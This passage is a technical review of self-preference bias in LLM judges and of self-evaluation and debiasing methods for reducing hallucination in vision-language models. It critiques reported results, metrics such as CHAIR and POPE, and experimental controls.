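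Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a much stronger bias in one newer model. They asked judges whether computer programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests to check. Their measure is a ratio:

self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing the judge's own failures / rate for unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was 20, gpt-oss-120B's was 6, and the other ten judges' ratios were between 0.8 and 2.2. A ratio of 20 implies that GPT-5 wrongly passed at most 5% of unrelated models' failures, since it can't pass more than 100% of its own. GPT-5's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot than other models' mistakes, but its ratio was still between 5 and 12, depending on the comparison model, when the researchers used only tests that both models had failed.

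On HealthBench, which grades medical advice by less objective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself 10.9.

Self-preference disappeared in a test without model-written text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate one another's choices on a seven-point scale without knowing which model made them. GPT-5.5 rated its own choices 0.86 points higher on average, but other judges also tended to rate the strong selections highly. After controlling for this and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Because every model chose from the same prewritten sentences, the experiment can't rule out a preference for familiar wording.

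Labeling a selection as "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its rating by about 0.4 points, regardless of its actual source. A self-judgment prompt should therefore leave out who wrote the sentence. Yang and colleagues' prompts refer only to "the description" or "the answer".

### Attempts to remove the preference

Familiar wording seems to be only part of the cause. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preferences when comparing answers in different languages. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference persisted among the texts with the lowest perplexity. Whether the judge recognized its own work was a better predictor of self-preference. For the open models' own programs, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge identified the program as its own and 0.72 when it did not.

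*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) reduced judges' preference for their own answers by replacing a few words with synonyms to hide the author's style. The bias returned when the paper removed stylistic differences more thoroughly. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead changed the judge's internal activations and cut unjustified self-preference by up to 97%, but the same change had unstable effects when the judge's own answer was better.

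More reasoning does not reliably reduce the bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that writing long reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful bias. Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter baseline, found that it helped some models but made the Qwen models worse. Pombal and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort did not reduce the bias of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

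The evidence for using several judges is stronger. A majority vote of five models from different families lowered the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4.2. Some bias remained, partly because the judges made some of the same mistakes. A panel also loses the main advantage of self-judgment, which is not needing a second model.

### Why a blind score may not catch it

Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds of any sentence written in its own style. It adds this bonus with or without the source document, so the formula keeps both the bonus and the prior at full weight.

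This matters little when a model ranks five of its own sentences, because all five get the bonus. Sentences with more typical wording could still get a larger bonus than the others. The problem is more serious when a developer mixes the model's sentences with text by people or other models, or applies one threshold to text from all these sources.

A shared misunderstanding is harder to correct. A comment on the forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* points out that judging an answer implicitly requires answering the question again. Two copies of the same model are more likely to give the same answer, so the judge is more likely to accept the writer's mistake.

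Suppose a model misreads an article saying that a council "did not reject" a plan and writes "The council rejected the plan." It then misreads the article again when judging that sentence. The log-odds might be 2 with the article and 0 without it, giving a debiased score of 4. The misreading happens only when the article is present, so the formula counts its effect as evidence and doubles it.

### Self-evaluation during writing

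Yang and colleagues' decoding method, DSGD, has predecessors in text-only models. *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (2023) has the model propose several candidates for each step of a solution and evaluate them, then continues the search from the more promising ones. DSGD is similar but works with sentences instead of reasoning steps.

Unlike DSGD, which always takes the top candidate, the search includes some randomness, controlled by a temperature. This keeps some alternatives available when the self-evaluation is wrong.

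*RAIN* (2023) uses a method similar to the rollback in CLOSE. The model evaluates its text as it writes and can rewind to try a different continuation. This is meant to make responses fit human preferences, including on safety, without changing the model's parameters. Evaluating and rewinding slow down writing, so the researchers suggest using RAIN to generate training data and then fine-tuning the model on it. DSR later moved the work of judging sentences into training in much the same way.

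More recent search methods can use a separate evaluator. In *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), it scores unfinished solutions to maths problems, and the search keeps only the best. With a budget of 20 and five solutions kept, each of the five gets four new continuations. The search can run for up to 24 rounds, so one problem may require 480 evaluations, or 2,400 with the largest budget of 100. A blind score would double the number of judgments, adding noticeable computation at that scale. It is also unclear what to withhold, since a step such as "so 12 apples remain" means little without the problem.

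### Self-evaluation as a training signal

*Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024) uses a model's judgments of its own answers as a reward for training it to be more accurate. The paper tests the method on multiple-choice questions, short answers and longer texts, using the benchmarks TruthfulQA and BioGEN. The model judges its answers using only its internal knowledge (the closed-book case), so there is no document to remove.

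*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) extended the approach to general instruction following. Llama 2 70B wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them, and the researchers used the scores to build preference pairs for DPO. They repeated this for three rounds. The final model ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, and it also became better at judging responses. But AlpacaEval also uses a language model as the judge, so part of the gain could reflect preferences that language models share.

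The judge scores a response out of five by adding up points, such as one for relevance and another for covering a substantial part of the question. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces this prompt and builds on the method by making a model's different internal rewards agree. A five-point scale is coarse enough that two responses can get the same score, which gives no preference between them. The log-odds of a "yes" would break most of these ties.

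*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the original self-rewarding method worked poorly for mathematics. The paper's method has the model judge individual reasoning steps, much as DSR judges individual sentences.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a simplified version, in which a response's reward is the log-probability the model already gives it. Training then aims to widen the gap between two responses' log-probabilities by the difference in their rewards. If response A starts out twice as probable as response B, meeting this target exactly makes it four times as probable after one round, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. If B is the better response, these repeated rounds carry the same danger as repeated training on majority votes.

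## Testing whether the method worked

Yang and colleagues measured how much the debiasing helps by removing it from each of their three methods and repeating the tests. Self-judgment without a blind score provided more than half of the improvement in every case.

### What the debiasing adds

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5. The starting point is a random choice among the five candidate sentences for DSGD, and the original model for DSR and FGSD.

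| Method and measure | Starting point | Plain self-judgment | Debiased | Share of the reduction due to debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGD, CHAIR_S | 24.4 | 19.0 | 15.2 | 41% |
| DSR, CHAIR_S | 48.8 | 30.2 | 27.1 | 14% |
| FGSD, attack success rate | 73.1% | 16.5% | 14.8% | 3% |

The shares look small partly because plain self-judgment had already removed many errors. Of the errors that remained, debiasing removed 20% for DSGD and about 10% each for DSR and FGSD.

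Random choice is a weak baseline for DSGD. It did worse than greedy decoding, which had a CHAIR_S of 22.4, probably because the diversity penalty pushes most candidates away from the model's most likely wording. Compared with greedy decoding, plain self-judgment lowers CHAIR_S by 3.4 points, and debiasing lowers it by another 3.8. But plain self-judgment has a slightly worse CHAIR_I, at 6.2 against greedy decoding's 5.8. This can happen if captions mention fewer objects, because each mistake is then a larger share of the total.

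For DSR, the check on whole answers matters even less than the debiasing. CHAIR_S was 28.9 without the check, so the check accounts for 8% of the reduction. Debiasing also did little for most other abilities. The VizWiz score rose from 50.0 to 54.0 without debiasing and to 54.2 with it, while the score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, was slightly higher without it. The main exception was the MME cognition score, which rose from 348.2 to 370.0 without debiasing and to 379.2 with it.

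The training ablation has no random-choice baseline. Training a model on randomly labelled pairs would show how much of DSR's improvement comes from the judgments and how much from the training itself. Chen and colleagues found that a model learned almost nothing from its own unselected captions, which suggests that the judgments matter, but they used a different training method.

The amount of debiasing was critical for FGSD. With α at 1 instead of 0.1, the attack success rate was 20.6%, worse than with no debiasing. This was true in all six scenarios.

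The threshold may explain this. FGSD sets it at the highest score among safe sentences, and a large α can raise that score. Suppose one safe sentence scores 22 with or without the image, and another scores 21 with the image and 19 without it. At α = 0.1, their debiased scores are 22 and 21.2, so the threshold is 22. At α = 1, they are 22 and 23, so the threshold is 23. A harmful sentence that scores 22.5 with or without the image exceeds the first threshold but not the second. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they recalculated the threshold for each α. If they did not, changing α would also have changed how strict the test was.

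### Figures that do not match

FGSD's average attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 is 19.3% in the main results but 14.8% in both ablation tables, although α is 0.1 throughout and the rates without a defence are identical. This 4.5-point gap is more than twice the 1.7-point reduction from debiasing in the ablation. In all six scenarios, FGSD's rate in the main results is higher than the ablation's rate for self-judgment without debiasing. Whether debiasing helps or hurts therefore depends on which FGSD figures are correct.

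DSGD's CHAIR_I on LLaVA-1.5 is 4.0 in the main results and 5.0 in the ablation, while CHAIR_S is 15.2 in both. If 5.0 is correct, the improvement over greedy decoding is 14% instead of 31%, and LURE, Woodpecker and HALC all did better than DSGD on this measure.

DSGD's headline reduction of 47.6% for mPLUG-Owl2 is hard to reproduce, and so is its 42.4% for InstructBLIP. For InstructBLIP, Yang and colleagues' results give reductions from greedy decoding of 30.7% for CHAIR_S and 46.5% for CHAIR_I.

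Yang and colleagues say they used 500 images, but some of their scores cannot come from a single run on that many. With 500 captions, each caption that contains a hallucination adds 0.2 points to CHAIR_S, so DSR's score of 27.1 would require 135.5 such captions. Yang and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used a different number of images, but they mention neither.

The text and tables contain no error bars, random seeds or significance tests, which matters most for small differences. Debiasing adds 3.8 points to DSGD, or 19 of 500 captions. If the two sets of captions were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 4.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

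However, both versions describe the same images, so a more sensitive test can use only the captions that changed. Suppose debiasing removed the hallucinations from 40 captions and introduced them into 21 others. The difference of 19 would be 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is unlikely to be chance. If 60 captions improved and 41 got worse, the same difference would be only 1.9 standard errors from zero. Yang and colleagues give only the totals, so readers cannot run this test.

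### The case against contrastive decoding

Similar methods have produced gains that turned out to have other causes. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) examined VCD, which subtracts the logits a model gives for a noisy image. On POPE questions about random MSCOCO objects, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%, but it also raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%. Since "yes" is correct for half the questions, the model had been answering "no" too often, and almost any push towards "yes" could have improved its accuracy.

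On another image collection, GQA, the model's answer was already "yes" for 54.0% of the hardest questions. VCD raised this share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

When LLaVA-1.5 was given only the noisy MSCOCO images, it answered "yes" just 28.2% of the time, so subtracting those logits made "yes" more likely for the original images. Yin and colleagues got similar gains from changes that could not reduce hallucination. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised accuracy to 87.6%. Changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close raised it to 89.6%, which is higher than VCD's accuracy.

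VCD's cut-off for implausible tokens also helps when a model samples its answers. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 had to say whether a picture contained a mobile phone. It gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling would be wrong about one time in 11. The cut-off removes "yes" because it is less than a tenth as probable as "no", so the model always answers correctly, as it would with greedy decoding. On GQA, the cut-off alone produced between 52% and 93% of VCD's gain, depending on the model and the questions, so Yin and colleagues overstate their results when they attribute nearly all of VCD's gains under sampling to the cut-off.

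Bendre and colleagues then tested whether VCD's correction responds to hallucination. On 9,000 POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to 3,453 objects that were present and 257 that were not. VCD raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.60 on average for the real objects and 3.32 for the hallucinated ones, and it made 96.5% of the hallucinated answers more confident. The correction's AUROC was 0.523, with a 95% confidence interval (0.49 to 0.55) that includes chance (0.5). The test could have detected a useful correction, because an artificial one designed to make "yes" less likely for absent objects reached 0.885.

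Adding a constant of 0.84 to every question's log-odds raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, while VCD scored 85.0%. But Bendre and colleagues chose the constant that worked best on the test questions and did not adjust VCD's scores in the same way, so the comparison favours the constant.

The results for captions are more damaging to VCD. The table shows CHAIR_S for three models:

| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
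|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

VCD did worse than its cut-off used alone, and greedy decoding did best on every model. Yin and colleagues also tested VCD without sampling, and it raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 21.6 to 25.4.

Finally, Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's changes to the logits with random noise of the same mean and standard deviation. Over three runs on LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_S averaged 51.4 with noise and 57.2 with VCD. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.38, so it would have changed most probabilities only slightly. The comparison shows that VCD's changes did more harm than small random ones, but it doesn't show that noise reduces hallucination.

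### What carries over to self-judgment

These experiments tested the formula with noisy images, misleading instructions or weakened visual information. None of them withheld the image or used the formula to rank finished sentences, so they do not refute DSGD.

Self-introspective decoding (SID) obtains its second set of logits by keeping only the least useful visual tokens. It raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.11 for real objects and 1.61 for hallucinated ones. A uniform shift does not affect a ranking, so the difference between these increases would be useful for ranking, and SID's AUROC of 0.691 reflects that. Bendre and colleagues count the same result as a failure because both numbers are positive.

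Noisy images also retain some evidence of the objects in them, a leak that a true blind score avoids. A classifier using LLaVA-1.5's hidden states could still detect whether an object was present in the noisy images, with an AUROC of 0.777.

The objection about greedy decoding has less force against DSGD. The method has no cut-off for tokens, and its ablation compares ways of choosing among candidates generated with the same search settings. Better search alone therefore cannot explain why the debiased score beat the plain one.

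The objection about "yes" answers applies to DSR's 1.2-point gain on POPE. Bendre and colleagues gained 1.4 points by adding a constant. Yang and colleagues do not report the share of "yes" answers before and after training, so DSR may simply have made the model more willing to say "yes".

*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of withholding the image. Its method, SAFE, replaces the image's features with zeros and measures how much the log-probability of each word in a caption changes. The change should be larger for words that depend on the image than for words the model could have guessed without it.

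The signal only weakly distinguished the 115 hallucinated words from the 9,282 others in 100 captions of MSCOCO images, with an AUROC of 0.574. With so few hallucinations, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.63. Averaging the signal over each caption gave an AUROC of 0.464, so it could not identify which captions contained hallucinations.

In a smaller test on 50 images, SAFE's signal had an AUROC of 0.588, compared with 0.380 for the model's uncertainty about the next word. Reversing the direction of the uncertainty score would raise its AUROC to 0.620, so uncertainty separated the words at least as well as SAFE's signal did. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as a clear advantage for SAFE.

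SAFE's comparison is also harder than DSGD's. The 9,282 other words average about 93 per caption, so they must include words such as "the" and "with", which need little support from an image. SAFE also uses word probabilities from captioning, which are much less informative than answers to a direct question. The result shows that removing the image does not automatically produce a good signal, but it does not establish whether a blind score improves a judge's answers.

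### How the measurements can mislead

**Caption length.** If each object has a probability p of being false and a caption mentions n objects, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5%, the chance is 23% for five objects and 40% for ten. A method that only halves the number of objects would therefore seem to reduce hallucination by more than 40%.

Dividing CHAIR_S by length does not fully solve this. In the example, it gives 4.5 points per object for the short caption and 4.0 for the long one, although their error rates are the same. The result can also depend on how length is counted. Zhao and colleagues report 0.60 points per word for SAFE and 0.62 for beam search, but dividing by the average lengths they list beside the original CHAIR scores gives 0.56 and 0.55, which reverses the order.

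When Wang and Lai used CLOSE's strictest setting on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell from 80.1% to 53.7%, and F1 fell from 82.9 to 69.6. The mildest setting raised F1 to 84.8, so the strictest setting was far from the best overall, despite having the best CHAIR score.

**Words that CHAIR misunderstands.** The colour orange is not the only word that CHAIR miscounts. It can also count "seated" as a seat and "tied" as a tie, and it counts the dog in "there is no dog". Wang and Lai found that these mistakes were rare in LLaVA-1.5's captions but common in those of newer models:

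| Model | Hallucinations according to CHAIR | Miscounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 431 | 9 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 214 | 51 | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 440 | 127 | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 491 | 140 | 29% |

The newer models write longer captions, which may give these words more chances to appear. The miscounts can make an improvement look smaller than it is. At CLOSE's strictest setting for Qwen3-VL-8B, CHAIR_S fell by 58% with the miscounts included and by 94% without them.

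CHAIR checks only the objects on its list, so it misses substitutions such as the blender that replaced a toaster under CLOSE. It can also miss errors about listed objects. In one of CLOSE's rewritten captions, bottles "are scattered around the table", although the picture shows only one. CHAIR counts this as correct because the labels include a bottle.

POPE takes its answers from object labels made by human annotators, who sometimes make mistakes. If they miss a small cup, a model that correctly says "yes" when asked about it is marked wrong. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, a model that is right 90% of the time would score 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%. Random errors shrink the differences between models, while errors that mostly affect small objects could also penalise the models with the best vision. Researchers have examined the effect of these label errors and released a revised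 benchmark, RePOPE, which Wang and Lai also use.

POPE is also the wrong test for some methods. CLOSE acts only when a model names an object in its answer, so it never changes a plain "yes" or "no". Its POPE scores are identical to the original model's, even though it greatly changes captions.

On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions, SAFE scored 3.55, while the next-best method scored 1.69. A single GPT-based model graded the answers, and Zhao and colleagues caution that it may have favoured SAFE's shorter, more careful responses. SAFE's results on CHAIR and POPE were much closer to those of other methods.

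### A fairer test of the correction

The most useful experiment would give every scoring rule the same sentences to choose from. For each image, the model would write five continuations of the same partial caption and judge each one with and without the image. The researchers would save the log-odds from these judgments and use them to calculate every rule's scores. People who do not know which rule chose which sentence would then check the chosen sentences against the image.

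The debiased score needs several comparisons:

| Alternative rule | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Use the greedy sentence | Does the whole procedure help? |
| Choose a candidate at random | Does self-judgment help? |
| Use the plain score | Does the blind score help? |
| Shuffle the blind scores among the five candidates | Does each sentence need its own blind score? |
| Replace the blind scores with random noise | Would any correction of a similar size work? |

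The kitchen example shows how shuffling works. Each sentence keeps its score with the image but gets another sentence's blind score. With α at 1, one possible shuffle gives:

| Sentence | Score with the image | Own blind score | Debiased score | Shuffled blind score | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave on the counter (false) | 18 | 17 | 19 | 14 | 22 |
| Cat in the sink (true) | 17.5 | 14 | 21 | 16 | 19 |
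| Kettle on the stove (false) | 16.5 | 16 | 17 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Light through the window (true) | 17.9 | 16.5 | 19.3 | 16.4 | 19.4 |
| Clean, modern kitchen (unclear) | 17.2 | 16.4 | 18 | 17 | 17.4 |

The false microwave sentence now gets the highest score. A different shuffle might put the cat sentence first by luck, so the researchers should repeat the shuffle many times and average the results. If the blind score corrects for plausibility, shuffled scores should usually do worse than the plain score, because shuffling adds irrelevant variation. If shuffled scores work as well as the correct ones, the gain has another cause.

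After this test of single sentences, the researchers can use each rule to write full captions. They should compare captions with the same number of sentences, and report how long captions run without a set length, the share of real objects they mention, and F1. Yin and colleagues recommend counting the correct answers that a method turns into wrong ones. For captions, this means listing the true objects that disappear as well as the false ones. The researchers should also correct CHAIR scores for known miscounts and have people check a sample of captions for errors that CHAIR cannot detect.

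The number of images a test needs depends on how often the two methods' captions for an image differ in whether they contain a hallucination. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.8-point difference in CHAIR_S, a test needs about 660 images if the captions differ in this way for 12% of images, and about 1,100 if they differ for 20%. Repeatedly resampling the images, with each pair of captions kept together, gives a confidence interval. Wang and Lai resampled 2,000 times.

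Repeating DSGD with a new random seed would add little, because group beam search normally produces the same candidates each time. The test should instead use new sets of images or generate the candidates by sampling. For DSR, the test should repeat every training run with at least three seeds.

DSR also needs controls during training. One model would learn from randomly labelled pairs, and others from pairs chosen by plain, shuffled and debiased scores. All the models should get the same prompts and the same number of pairs, because filtering can leave some with more data. On POPE, researchers should report the share of "yes" answers and adjust each model's yes/no threshold on separate questions. Any gain that disappears after this adjustment came from a change in the model's tendency to answer "yes".

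For FGSD, each value of α needs its own threshold, set to give the same false-alarm rate on safe responses. The researchers can then compare how many harmful answers each version misses. Shuffling the blind scores between sentences would still be a useful control here, but subtracting the average blind score from every sentence's score would not, because the new threshold would cancel the subtraction.

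The tests should also include current models. Yang and colleagues' main experiments used LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, all from 2023. In Wang and Lai's tests, plain yes/no questions about objects already worked well on Qwen3-VL-8B, so a blind score has limited room to improve on them. Whole sentences are harder to judge, so debiasing may help more there. Researchers can check this by choosing α on one set of images and testing it on another. If the best α is close to zero, developers can drop the blind score and halve the number of judgments.
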